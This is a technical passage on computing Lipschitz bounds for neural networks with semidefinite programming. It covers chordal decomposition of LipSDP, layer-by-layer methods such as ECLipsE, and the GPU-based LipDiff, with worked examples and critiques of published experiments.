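Constraints that couple neurons add non-zero entries to LipSDP's matrix. Another way to improve LipSDP is to exploit the zeros the matrix already has. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so 6 of the 16 blocks are zero in a network with three hidden layers, and 94% are zero in one with 49. A solver that works on the whole matrix benefits little from these zeros, because the matrix's inverse is usually dense.

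In 2022, Xue and colleagues introduced Chordal-LipSDP, which replaces the single large constraint with one small constraint for each pair of neighbouring layers. Splitting a matrix constraint usually changes the answer, but Chordal-LipSDP gives exactly the same bound as LipSDP because of a theorem that links the positions of a matrix's zeros to the shape of a graph.

### The graph of a matrix

A symmetric matrix with n rows defines a graph with n vertices, one per row. An edge joins vertices i and j if the entry in row i and column j may be non-zero. For example, the matrix M with rows

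(1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1)

has the graph 1–2–3, with no edge between 1 and 3. The graph's maximal cliques (sets of mutually joined vertices to which no other vertex can be added) are {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

Each maximal clique corresponds to a small dense block. M is the sum of two blocks, one in rows 1 and 2 and one in rows 2 and 3, and each has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). They overlap only in the middle entry of M, where 2 splits into 1 + 1. As a quadratic form,

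vᵀMv = (v₁ + v₂)² + (v₂ + v₃)².

Both blocks are positive semidefinite, so M is too.

The middle entry, 2, can only be split as 1 + 1, because the two blocks receive s and 2 − s, and the two-by-two test requires both numbers to be at least 1. If the middle entry were 3, any s from 1 to 2 would work. If it were 1.9, no split would work, and the matrix would not be positive semidefinite, because its quadratic form equals −0.1 at v = (1, −1, 1).

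Checking the two overlapping submatrices of M without splitting the middle entry is not enough. If that entry is 1, both submatrices contain only ones and are positive semidefinite, but v = (1, −1, 1) gives vᵀMv = −1. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou, 2021) explains that checking the submatrices shows only whether the zeros in M could be replaced with numbers that make the matrix positive semidefinite. In this example, replacing both zeros with 1 does so.

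### Why the graph has to be chordal

A chord of a cycle is an edge between two of its vertices that are not next to each other in the cycle. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord. Chains, trees and complete graphs are all chordal.

A matrix with a chordal graph is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite blocks, one on each maximal clique. Zheng and colleagues trace this decomposition theorem to papers by Griewank and Toint (1984) and by Agler and others (1988).

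One direction holds because a sum of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. The other direction follows by completing squares, as in the Schur complement. Every chordal graph has a vertex whose neighbours are all joined to one another, so the vertex and its neighbours form a clique. Completing the square for that vertex's row splits off a square that involves only this clique. The remaining matrix changes only in entries indexed by the neighbours, which were already allowed to be non-zero, so all the zeros are preserved. Removing the vertex leaves a chordal graph, so repeating the step writes the whole matrix as a sum of squares, each within one clique.

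A cycle of four vertices without a chord shows what can go wrong. Take the matrix with rows

(√2, 1, 0, −1), (1, √2, 1, 0), (0, 1, √2, 1) and (−1, 0, 1, √2).

The matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 2√2, so it is positive semidefinite. Its graph is a square without diagonals, and the maximal cliques are the four edges. The block for each edge has 1 or −1 off the diagonal, so it is positive semidefinite only if its two diagonal entries are non-negative and have a product of at least 1. Their sum is then at least 2, so the diagonal entries of four such blocks add up to at least 8, but those of the matrix add up to only 4√2 ≈ 5.66.

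The solution is to add a diagonal to the square, which means treating one of the zeros as an entry that may be non-zero. With an edge between vertices 2 and 4, the maximal cliques are {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, and the quadratic form becomes

(√2v₁ + v₂ − v₄)²/√2 + (v₂ + √2v₃ + v₄)²/√2.

The two blocks have the entries −1/√2 and 1/√2 for the pair (2, 4), and these cancel to give the original zero.

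Adding edges in this way is called chordal extension. It works for any graph, since adding every missing edge makes the graph complete and therefore chordal, but each added edge can enlarge the cliques. According to Zheng and colleagues, finding the smallest extension is NP-complete, although simple heuristics often come close. Once a graph is chordal, its maximal cliques can be found in linear time. A connected chordal graph with n vertices has at most n − 1 maximal cliques.

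### The cliques of LipSDP

LipSDP's matrix has one block of rows for the input and one for each hidden layer. Xue and colleagues treat all entries within a block, and all entries that link neighbouring blocks, as possibly non-zero. Each pair of consecutive layers then forms a clique, which is maximal because no edge skips a layer.

The graph is chordal because every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord. A vertex in the earliest layer that the cycle visits has two neighbours in the cycle, each in that layer or the next one. All vertices in these two layers are joined to one another, so the edge between the two neighbours is a chord.

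A 15 × 15 matrix made of five blocks of three rows splits into four 6 × 6 matrices. The largest network in the 2022 experiments, W50-D50 ("D50" counts weight matrices), has two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons. Its LipSDP matrix has 2 + 49 × 50 = 2,452 rows. Chordal-LipSDP replaces this matrix with 49 smaller ones, the first with 52 rows and the others with 100 each.

For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, this pattern is already a chordal extension of the sparsity pattern of LipSDP's matrix. In that matrix, each hidden layer except the last has a diagonal block, −2Tₖ, so two neurons in the same layer have no edge between them. Two neurons in one layer and two in the next can therefore form a square without diagonals. Treating each block as full adds the missing edges.

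### Splitting the proof of a bound

The small tanh network has only one hidden layer, so its matrix has a single clique. Chordal-LipSDP is then the same program as LipSDP and gives the same bound of 1.

Passing the output through another tanh neuron adds a second hidden layer and a second clique. The new network is

g(x) = tanh(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5),

and its true Lipschitz constant is about 0.85. Write Δh₁ and Δh₂ for the changes in tanh(x + 1) and tanh(x − 1), and Δk for the change in the new neuron's output. With ρ = 1 and all multipliers equal to 1, LipSDP's quadratic form is

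−Δx² − 2Δh₁² − 2Δh₂² − Δk² + 2ΔxΔh₁ + 2ΔxΔh₂ + 2Δh₁Δk − 2Δh₂Δk.

It contains no term in ΔxΔk or Δh₁Δh₂, so its graph is a square without diagonals. As in the previous example, it does not split into one block per edge. The four blocks would need a total of 8 on the diagonal, in absolute value, but only 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 is available. It does split over the two larger cliques:

−(Δx − Δh₁ − Δh₂)² − (Δh₁ − Δh₂ − Δk)².

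Neither term is ever positive, which proves a Lipschitz bound of 1. The first term involves only the input and the first hidden layer, and the second involves only the two hidden layers. Expanding them gives −2Δh₁Δh₂ and +2Δh₁Δh₂, which cancel.

For a network with three hidden layers, the pieces are

| Layers | Top-left block | Off-diagonal block | Bottom-right block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and hidden layer 1 | −ρI | W₀ᵀT₁ | X₁ − 2T₁ |
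| Hidden layers 1 and 2 | −X₁ | W₁ᵀT₂ | X₂ − 2T₂ |
| Hidden layers 2 and 3 | −X₂ | W₂ᵀT₃ | W₃ᵀW₃ − 2T₃ |

The solver can choose any symmetric matrices for X₁ and X₂. Each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel when the pieces are added, and the sum is LipSDP's matrix. Xue and colleagues write this as an equality constraint, Z = Z₁ + ⋯ + Zₚ, where Z is LipSDP's matrix and each Zₖ is one of the p pieces, padded with zeros to full size. Chordal-LipSDP minimises ρ subject to this constraint and to every piece being negative semidefinite. Without the equality constraint, the solver could choose pieces unrelated to the network.

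The minimum is the same as LipSDP's because the same values of ρ and the multipliers are feasible in both programs. If every piece is negative semidefinite, so is their sum, which is LipSDP's matrix. Conversely, if LipSDP's matrix is negative semidefinite, then by the decomposition theorem it can be split into negative semidefinite pieces.

Each piece also has a direct interpretation. Read from last to first, the pieces prove the chain of inequalities

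‖Δf‖² ≤ Δh₂ᵀX₂Δh₂ ≤ Δh₁ᵀX₁Δh₁ ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²,

where Δh₁ and Δh₂ now stand for the changes in whole layers. Xₖ is a way of measuring the change in layer k that takes into account which directions matter to the later layers. In the network g, the measure for the first hidden layer is (Δh₁ − Δh₂)². It ignores changes that affect both neurons equally, because these cancel in the next layer.

This is why Chordal-LipSDP avoids the looser bound that comes from multiplying the bounds of sub-networks, as Fazlyab and colleagues did for their network with 500 hidden layers. Multiplying the bounds amounts to requiring Xₖ to be a multiple of the identity matrix at every cut, so all directions count equally. For g, this restriction gives a bound of 2 instead of 1.

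### What the smaller constraints cost

The work of factorising a dense matrix grows with the cube of its size, so the table compares the cubed matrix sizes for networks with two inputs and 50 neurons per hidden layer. The last column counts the entries the solver has to choose in the matrices Xₖ. LipSDP does not need these matrices.

| Depth (weight matrices) | Rows in LipSDP's matrix | Pieces | Size cubed, LipSDP relative to all pieces | Extra unknowns |
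|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 202 | 4 | 2.6 | 3,825 |
| 10 | 452 | 9 | 11 | 10,200 |
| 20 | 952 | 19 | 48 | 22,950 |
| 50 | 2,452 | 49 | 306 | 61,200 |

LipSDP itself has only 2,451 unknowns at depth 50, so the actual saving is smaller than the fourth column suggests. It is also hard to predict from operation counts alone.

In 2021, Zheng and colleagues wrote that most general-purpose solvers could not handle a semidefinite constraint with more than a few hundred rows, or more than a few thousand equations, on an ordinary computer. Pieces with 100 rows are well within the first limit, but the equality constraint for W50-D50 consists of about 183,000 equations, one for each entry that may be non-zero. A solver can handle this many only by exploiting the fact that each equation involves just one or two pieces.

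Only the solver uses the pieces. Once it finishes, anyone can insert ρ and the multipliers into LipSDP's original matrix and check that it is negative semidefinite. This check is useful because a numerical solver satisfies the equality constraint only approximately. The check takes one factorisation, whereas the solver needs several at every step.

### The experiments of 2022

Xue and colleagues tested Chordal-LipSDP on 50 random networks, each with two inputs and two outputs, with widths from 10 to 50 and depths from 5 to 50. They compared it with LipSDP, the product bound and the Combettes–Pesquet bound. They used the solver MOSEK on a 28-core computer with 125 gigabytes of memory.

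Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP on deep networks, especially above a depth of 20. At depths of 10 or less it was not necessarily faster, probably because setting up many small constraints and the large equality constraint takes more time than it saves unless the network is deep. The product bound took less than 0.1 seconds on every network. The Combettes–Pesquet method was fast on shallow networks but slowed so sharply with depth that it was run only up to depth 25. The running times were published only as plots, so it is hard to give an exact speed-up.

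A semidefinite program can be given to the solver in its original form or as its dual. The comparison was fair to LipSDP in that it used the dual form, which was almost always much faster for LipSDP. Xue and colleagues always solved Chordal-LipSDP in its original form because the dual was not noticeably faster.

The experiments are weak evidence about trained networks, because all the weights were drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread given as 1/2. A 50 × 50 matrix of such weights has a spectral norm of about 7 if 1/2 is the standard deviation, and about 10 if it is the variance. With 50 layers, the product bound exceeds 10⁴⁰, far above that of a typical trained classifier. Such large numbers also cause numerical difficulties, and Xue and colleagues found it helpful to rescale the weights first. The user can undo the effect of rescaling on LipSDP's bound afterwards,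 because the bound is proportional to each weight matrix.

They also say that Chordal-LipSDP uses more resources than LipSDP. On W50-D50, the operating system sometimes stopped the program when the parameter τ was 8 or more.

### The parameter τ

The parameter τ sets how far apart coupled neurons may be in the list of all hidden neurons. Xue and colleagues intended it to let users trade speed for accuracy. Each clique grows by up to τ rows, and for larger τ the last cliques merge. For five blocks of three rows, τ = 4 gives three cliques with 10, 10 and 9 rows, and τ = 11 gives a single clique containing the whole matrix. On W50-D50, τ = 6 adds about 14,700 multipliers but increases the largest clique only from 100 rows to 106.

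Increasing τ lowered the reported Lipschitz values by at least a factor of ten and took modestly more time. But these values are not valid bounds, because the constraints on pairs of neurons do not always hold. Only τ = 0 gives a valid bound, which is the same as the one from LipSDP-Neuron. The abstract of the amended paper still presents τ as a way to tighten the estimates.

The speed advantage at τ = 0 is unaffected because it depends only on the positions of the zeros. Xue and colleagues also reported better values than the product bound and the Combettes–Pesquet bound. At τ = 0, the bound is never looser than the product bound, but its advantage over the Combettes–Pesquet bound is less certain. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) found that the Combettes–Pesquet bound was the most accurate on smaller random networks, where it could be computed.

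Because of the error, only τ = 0 is valid, so Xu and Sivaranjani excluded Chordal-LipSDP from a later comparison, although the τ = 0 case would have been a natural competitor. On random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron failed to finish within 15 minutes at 30 layers, and LipSDP-Layer failed at 50. Chordal-LipSDP had been much faster than LipSDP at these depths in 2022, but Xu and Sivaranjani's results do not show whether it would have finished in time.

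### Other ways to handle depth

Control theory gives a similar chain of inequalities if one treats a network as a dynamical system in which each layer is a time step. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) takes this approach and derives one matrix constraint per layer, linked by quadratic functions that play the role of the Xₖ. It uses these instead of a single large, sparse constraint, again to reduce computation, and also covers convolutional and residual layers.

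In a 2026 paper on neural networks in feedback loops, Wang and colleagues describe EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem. It has the same optimal bound, and its solutions can be converted into LipSDP solutions. Other methods eliminate the layers of LipSDP's matrix one after another instead of solving for all the pieces together. Syed and Hu wrote in 2025 that methods based on LipSDP, including those that decompose it into smaller programs, were still much less scalable than the product bound.

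### Verifying other properties

Chordal decomposition can also speed up proofs about a network's outputs. DeepSDP, a semidefinite program by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, checks whether a network satisfies a condition for every input in a region, for example that a predicted position stays below a limit. It works with the neurons' values instead of how they change between two inputs, so the biases matter and the matrix has an extra row for the constant 1, which is linked to every other row.

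Checking a condition such as ‖f(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖ can complicate the graph. The condition involves both the input and the output, so it links the first block of the matrix to the last. The layers then form a long cycle without a chord.

Newton and Papachristodoulou avoided this problem in 2021 by allowing only conditions on the output. They used chordal decomposition to speed up a version of DeepSDP for ReLU networks. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) removed the restriction and proved that the resulting pattern is chordal, which Newton and Papachristodoulou had only conjectured for their version. Its method, Chordal-DeepSDP, joins the last hidden layer to every other layer, so each clique contains two consecutive layers, the last hidden layer and the constant. By the decomposition theorem, Chordal-DeepSDP can prove exactly the same properties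 as DeepSDP.

The extra layer makes each clique about 50% larger. Xue and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, which sets the entries between the last layer and the other two to zero in most of the pieces so that those pieces can be split again. Anything proved with the second version is still true, but it might fail to prove something the first can. The added zeros bring back a ring without a chord, so the decomposition theorem no longer guarantees that the two versions are equivalent. Xue and colleagues conjecture that they are, and saw no loss of accuracy in their experiments.

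The DeepSDP experiments used trained networks, unlike those on Chordal-LipSDP. Xue and colleagues trained ReLU networks to predict how a cart with a pole balanced on it moves in 0.05 seconds, and chained copies of a network to predict further ahead. One network had four hidden layers of 40 neurons. Three copies of it have 12 hidden layers and a matrix with about 484 rows, and DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on them, even on a server with 692 gigabytes. The chordal versions handled ten copies, and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 handled thirty, which have 120 hidden layers.

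Giving the solver the dual form of DeepSDP removed much of this advantage. This change alone often made DeepSDP more than ten times faster. DeepSDP was then faster than Chordal-DeepSDP on nearly all the runs with the 40-neuron network, typically by more than a factor of three. It was also faster than Chordal-DeepSDP-2 when the network was shallow enough, but Chordal-DeepSDP-2 still scaled best with depth.

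Xue and colleagues found the effect surprising and suspected that the solver's internal heuristics caused it. Another possible cause is the number of equations. If the software turns every entry of a 485-row symmetric matrix into a separate equation, it creates about 118,000 of them, and a dense linear system of that size takes 111 gigabytes to store. The dual form needs only about one equation per multiplier. Whatever the cause, a reported speed-up from chordal decomposition means little unless the undecomposed program was also solved in its faster form.

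### Wide layers

Chordal decomposition keeps each layer whole, so every piece, or clique, is at least as large as two neighbouring layers combined. A network with one hidden layer has a single clique and gains nothing from the decomposition. For example, the network with 3,000 hidden neurons that took LipSDP-Neuron 735 seconds in 2019 would take just as long. Two neighbouring convolutional layers of 25,088 neurons each would form a clique with 50,176 rows.

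The matrices Xₖ also grow quickly with width. The solver has to find 1,275 numbers where two pieces share a layer of 50 neurons, and 500,500 where they share a layer of 1,000.

A wide input is less of a problem because, for activation slopes between 0 and 1, LipSDP's bound depends on the first weight matrix W₀ only through W₀W₀ᵀ. If a network has 784 inputs and 100 neurons in its first hidden layer, the user can replace W₀ with a 100 × 100 matrix L that satisfies LLᵀ = W₀W₀ᵀ. This reduces the first clique from 884 rows to 200 without changing the bound.

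Wide hidden layers are also difficult for later semidefinite methods. In a 2025 comparison, Xu and Sivaranjani found that one such method, GLipSDP, worked well on deep networks but failed on their wide networks once the layers had more than 60 neurons.

One could split the cliques further and accept a looser bound. Zheng and colleagues describe factor-width decompositions, which write a dense matrix as a sum of positive semidefinite blocks of a chosen size, such as two rows each. Any matrix that can be written this way is positive semidefinite, so the resulting bound is still valid. But many positive semidefinite matrices cannot be written this way, including the four-cycle with √2 on its diagonal, which would need 2 there. For the network g, blocks of two rows give a Lipschitz bound of 2, which is no better than multiplying the spectral norms.

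## Can the bound be computed one layer at a time?

Chordal-LipSDP breaks LipSDP's large constraint into small ones, but the solver must still satisfy them all together. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, instead goes through the network once, from input to output. At each hidden layer it solves one small semidefinite program and fixes that layer's multipliers, so its computing time grows linearly with depth. However, multipliers that suit the first few layers may not be the best for the whole network, so the bound can be looser than LipSDP's.

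### Eliminating the layers in turn

Take LipSDP's constraint for slopes between 0 and 1, divide it by −ρ and write Λₖ = 2Tₖ/ρ for the rescaled multipliers. The block for the input becomes the identity matrix. Taking its Schur complement removes the input's rows and columns and changes only the block for the first hidden layer, because the input has no link to any other layer. The next Schur complement removes the first hidden layer in the same way. Starting from M₀ = I, this gives the recursion

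Mₖ = Λₖ − ¼ΛₖWₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀΛₖ for k = 1, …, m.

This procedure, called block Cholesky elimination, is exact. The multipliers satisfy the strict form of LipSDP's constraint if and only if M₁, …, Mₘ are all positive definite and ρ is larger than ‖WₘMₘ⁻¹Wₘᵀ‖₂. The square root of that norm is the best bound these multipliers can give.

If the input changes by Δx, the change Δhₖ in hidden layer k satisfies ΔhₖᵀMₖΔhₖ ≤ ‖Δx‖². The matrix Mₖ therefore defines an ellipsoid that contains every change in that layer that an input change of length 1 can cause. The matrices Xₖ in the chordal decomposition serve the same purpose, but the solver has to find their entries, whereas the recursion computes the entries of Mₖ from the multipliers. The recursion contains products and inverses of the multipliers, so it cannot serve as the linear constraint of one semidefinite program for all layers. ECLipsE avoids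 this problem by optimising one layer at a time.

### What the greedy choice loses

The weight matrix Wₖ maps the ellipsoid for hidden layer k to an ellipsoid for the inputs of the next layer. ECLipsE chooses Λₖ to minimise the longest half-axis of this second ellipsoid. It does this by maximising c subject to Mₖ ⪰ cWₖᵀWₖ, which gives a longest half-axis of length 1/√c. Another Schur complement turns the constraint into an LMI with twice as many rows as the layer has neurons. For a layer of 50 neurons, the program has 100 rows and 51 unknowns.

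In the small tanh network, both neurons can share one multiplier λ. M₁ then has eigenvalue λ − λ²/2 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue λ along (−1, 1), so it is positive definite for λ between 0 and 2. The output weights (−1, 1) lie along the second direction, so the bound is √(2/λ), which approaches LipSDP's value of 1 as λ approaches 2. M₁ is singular at λ = 2, so software has to use a slightly smaller λ. With λ = 1.99, the bound is 1.0025.

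ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron agree for networks with one hidden layer, because the greedy step then optimises the final bound, but they can differ for deeper networks. For example, LipSDP gives a bound of 1 for the network g(x) = tanh(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5). Suppose we add a neuron to the second hidden layer that receives the sum of the two first-layer neurons' outputs and has an output weight of 0. This changes neither the function nor LipSDP's bound.

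ECLipsE, however, fixes the first layer's multipliers before it reaches the output weights. With free slopes, an input change of 1 can change the sum by 2 but the difference by only 1, so the sum determines the longest half-axis. The best multiplier for the sum is λ = 1, which gives the difference a half-axis of length √2 and makes ECLipsE's final bound √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of 1.

### ECLipsE-Fast

ECLipsE-Fast avoids semidefinite programs altogether. It uses one multiplier λₖ for all neurons in a layer and ignores the next weight matrix. If σₖ is the spectral norm of Wₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀ, the smallest eigenvalue of Mₖ is λₖ − λₖ²σₖ/4. This is largest for

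λₖ = 2/σₖ,

which makes it equal to 1/σₖ. In the small network, W₀W₀ᵀ has spectral norm 2, so λ = 1 and the bound is √2. That is halfway, as a ratio, between LipSDP's bound of 1 and the product bound of 2.

The same calculation shows that ECLipsE-Fast is never looser than the product bound. Since no eigenvalue of Mₖ is below 1/σₖ, the next norm σₖ₊₁ is at most ‖Wₖ‖₂²σₖ. Multiplying the factors ‖Wₖ‖₂² across all layers gives the square of the product bound. Geometrically, ECLipsE-Fast keeps each layer's ellipsoid, while the product bound replaces it with the smallest ball that contains it.

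The power method can estimate the spectral norms, though its estimates are slightly low. The bound remains valid even if an estimate of σₖ is too low by almost a factor of two, because Mₖ stays positive definite for any λₖ below 4/σₖ. Only the last norm, which gives the bound itself, needs a safety margin.

### Comparison with LipSDP

Xu and Sivaranjani tested both algorithms on random ReLU networks, using a laptop with a 12-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. They scaled each weight matrix to a random spectral norm between 0.4 and 1.8. The table gives the Lipschitz bounds, with computing times in brackets. A dash means no result within 15 minutes.

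| Hidden layers × neurons | Product bound | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 100 | 0.626 | 0.526 (15 s) | 0.527 (8 s) | 0.575 (10 s) | 0.577 (0.02 s) |
| 19 × 100 | 0.346 | 0.276 (789 s) | 0.276 (36 s) | 0.310 (210 s) | 0.310 (0.07 s) |
| 49 × 40 | 260.8 | 137.0 (499 s) | 137.4 (28 s) | 190.5 (216 s) | 191.7 (0.04 s) |
| 99 × 100 | 95.3 | – | 57.7 (189 s) | – | 74.6 (0.19 s) |

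Wherever LipSDP-Neuron finished, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% higher. ECLipsE-Fast came similarly close to LipSDP-Layer and was thousands of times faster on the deeper networks. Random weights may make the greedy method look better than it is, because their later layers rarely suppress the direction that an earlier layer magnifies most.

ECLipsE can give a tighter bound than LipSDP-Layer. It can also give a tighter bound than LipSDP-Neuron when the user splits the network into sub-networks and multiplies their bounds. With 49 hidden layers of 150 neurons, for example, ECLipsE's bound was 74.4% of the product bound, and split LipSDP-Neuron's was 75.8%. ECLipsE cannot improve on LipSDP-Neuron applied to the whole network at once, because ECLipsE's multipliers also satisfy LipSDP's constraint. When the abstract describes ECLipsE's bounds as "very close to or even better than" those of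 existing methods, "even better" therefore applies only to the first two comparisons.

The Combettes–Pesquet bounds reported for the same experiments are too small to be correct. With one hidden layer, this bound is always at least half the product bound, but for 20 neurons the reported value is 0.469, while half the product bound is 0.510. Every reported value is almost exactly half the LipSDP-Layer value, so a factor of 2 was probably omitted from the calculation. These data therefore don't support the apparent finding that the Combettes–Pesquet bound is the most accurate on small networks.

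Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that LipSDP's running time grows with the fourth power of both depth and width, though in their timings LipSDP-Neuron's grew more slowly, roughly with the cube of depth. They estimate that the running times of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast grow in proportion to depth, but with the fourth power of width for ECLipsE and the cube of width for ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. With 49 hidden layers, raising the width from 150 to 200 neurons increased its time from 388 to 1,387 seconds, and at 300 neurons it did not finish within half an hour. ECLipsE-Fast took only 16 seconds at 1,000 neurons, but its bound there was just 9% below the product bound.

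### The closed-form bounds of 2025

Syed and Hu generalised ECLipsE-Fast. Write Fₖ for the matrix Wₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀ, whose spectral norm is σₖ. The recursion gives a valid bound for any multipliers with

Λₖ⁻¹ ≻ ¼Fₖ,

meaning that Λₖ⁻¹ − ¼Fₖ is positive definite. The task is therefore to find a diagonal matrix that is larger than a given matrix in this sense, and linear algebra offers several quick ways to do it. Syed and Hu propose four:

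- ECLipsE-SN multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's λₖ by a constant c between 0 and 2.
- ECLipsE-GC uses Gershgorin's circle theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The multiplier for neuron i is 2c divided by the sum of the absolute values in row i of Fₖ, so no spectral norm is necessary until the end.
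- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns of Fₖ before applying the same theorem.
- ECLipsE-Shift accounts for the diagonal of Fₖ exactly and uses a spectral norm only for the rest.

For the small network, ECLipsE-SN and ECLipsE-GC both give a bound of √(2/c). The bound is √2 at c = 1, the value ECLipsE-Fast uses. It falls to 1.24 at c = 1.3 and approaches 1 as c approaches 2. In deeper networks, a larger c does not always give a smaller bound, because it lengthens the ellipsoid in some directions and shortens it in others. Every allowed c gives a valid bound, so a user can try many values and all four formulas and keep the smallest result.

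In each layer, the multipliers that reproduce the product bound depend only on the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to that layer, whereas the newer formulas use Fₖ, which depends on how those matrices align. In the small network, the product bound and ECLipsE-Fast use the same rescaled multiplier, λ = 1, but the product bound sets ρ = 4 where ρ = 2 is enough.

On digit classifiers with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Shift was always the best of the four formulas, lowering ECLipsE-Fast's bound by 3% to 8%. For random networks, Syed and Hu ran Xu and Sivaranjani's code and obtained the same ECLipsE-Fast values, so the two sets of results are comparable. On a random network with 99 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, ECLipsE-GC lowered ECLipsE-Fast's bound from 74.6 to 67.6, about 40% of the way to ECLipsE's 57.7. ECLipsE-GCS gave 91.3 on the same network, slightly below the product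 bound of 95.3. Nobody knows how to predict which formula will work best for a given network.

### LipDiff

The methods described so far save time by using multipliers that may not be optimal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, keep all the multipliers free but change the solver. Their program, LipDiff, solves EP-LipSDP, which restates LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem. It runs on graphics processors and improves all the multipliers together in small gradient steps, much like training a network.

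Gradient steps do not fit easily with a semidefinite constraint, so EP-LipSDP replaces the constraint with a penalty. Let z be a trial value for the Lipschitz bound, and let α be the largest eigenvalue of the constraint matrix, which should not be positive. LipDiff minimises

z + κ · max(0, α).

The penalty weight κ must be large enough that violating the constraint never improves the penalized objective. Wang and colleagues obtain a suitable value by adding redundant constraints that limit how far each neuron's output can change. For one hidden layer and one output, κ is 1 plus half the sum of the squared lengths of the rows of W₀, so it is 2 for the small network.

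LipDiff can stop at any step and return the penalised value as a proven bound, as long as the multipliers are non-negative. Suppose α is positive, so the trial values violate the constraint. Raising z by κα, and the variables of the redundant constraints by suitable amounts, subtracts exactly α from every eigenvalue of the matrix. The constraint then holds, and the new z equals the penalised value.

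For the small network, suppose the other variables have their optimal values but z is 0.9, which is not a valid bound because it is below the true constant of 0.9335. The largest eigenvalue is then 0.136, and the penalised value is 0.9 + 2 × 0.136 ≈ 1.17. This is a valid bound, though looser than LipSDP's bound of 1.

LipDiff speeds up its steps with the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates the largest eigenvalue using only matrix-vector products. These estimates approach the eigenvalue from below, so a bound calculated from one can be too small. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvalue exactly for the numbers they report.

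The other precaution is to keep the smallest value found, including the initial one. LipDiff starts from multipliers that reproduce the product bound, and Wang and colleagues state that the result is never worse than that bound. But a gradient step can increase the penalised value, and their published pseudocode returns the last value instead of the smallest, so the guarantee does not hold without this precaution.

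This may explain why the evidence conflicts. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff on random networks, it returned values from 1.7 to more than a million times the product bound. In deep networks, the penalty weight adds up contributions from every neuron, so even a slight violation of the constraint can make the penalised value very large. A poor starting point can also inflate the result. On a small convolutional network, Wang and colleagues got 14.8 when they started from the product bound and 2,202 when they started from a random point.

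The main experiments ran on a server with four A100 GPUs and 528 GB of RAM. LipSDP used the MOSEK solver on the server's CPU. All the bounds are for a single output of the classifier.

| Network | Rows in matrix | Product bound | LipSDP | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.90 (29 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.8 | Out of memory | 14.8 (179 s) |
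| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.5 | Out of memory | 14.8 (2,777 s) |

A version of LipDiff with exact eigenvalues throughout reached the ten-hour time limit on the network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It returned a bound of 18.5, still about half the product bound. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, LipDiff's memory use grew roughly quadratically with the size of the matrix, from 118 megabytes for the smallest network to 60 gigabytes for the largest, although they describe the growth as roughly linear.

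The first network also has a lower bound of 1.57, so its true constant could be as little as a third of LipSDP's value. Solving LipSDP more efficiently cannot reduce any difference between LipSDP's value and the true constant.

A later experiment suggests that the greedy choice in ECLipsE can loosen its bound by more than 1%. In a 2026 paper on feedback loops, a different team, Wang, Seiler and colleagues, used bounds from LipDiff and ECLipsE in the same test of how strongly disturbances affect a controlled system. For one system with a network of 60 layers of 50 neurons, the guaranteed limit was 9.20 with LipDiff's bound and 10.58 with ECLipsE's. The test uses no information about the network except its Lipschitz bound, so ECLipsE's bound must have been larger.

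### Convolutional and residual networks

Any of these methods works on a convolution written as an ordinary matrix, but the matrix repeats the same few filter weights at every position. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* uses control theory to take advantage of this repetition. It treats a convolution as a dynamical system that moves along the signal and stores its most recent inputs.

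For example, the filter yₜ = uₜ + uₜ₋₁ adds each entry of a signal to the one before it. Write u for the current entry and s for the remembered one. For all u and s,

(u + s)² ≤ 4u² + 2s² − 2u².

The left side is the squared output. The last two terms are twice the square of the remembered entry before and after the step. When the inequalities for all positions are added, these terms cancel except at the ends, where the leftover terms cannot increase the bound. The sum of the squared outputs is therefore at most 4 times the sum of the squared inputs, which proves a Lipschitz bound of 2. For a signal of 28 entries, the exact constant is 1.997.

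The numbers 4 and 2 come from a semidefinite constraint that has two rows for a signal of any length, whereas writing the convolution out would give a matrix with 28 rows. To extend the idea to a whole layer, one adds the activation inequalities with the same multiplier at every position of a channel. Images require two kinds of memory, one along the rows and one along the columns. The size of the program then depends on the number of channels and the filter size instead of the number of pixels. However, the bound can be looser because the multipliers can no longer vary by position.

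Residual layers also fit into a layer-by-layer calculation if one treats the skip connection and the branch it bypasses as a single block. Suppose that the matrix M describes the ellipsoid of possible changes before the block h + Gφ(Wh + b). The next matrix, M′, has to satisfy

(Δh + GΔa)ᵀM′(Δh + GΔa) ≤ ΔhᵀMΔh

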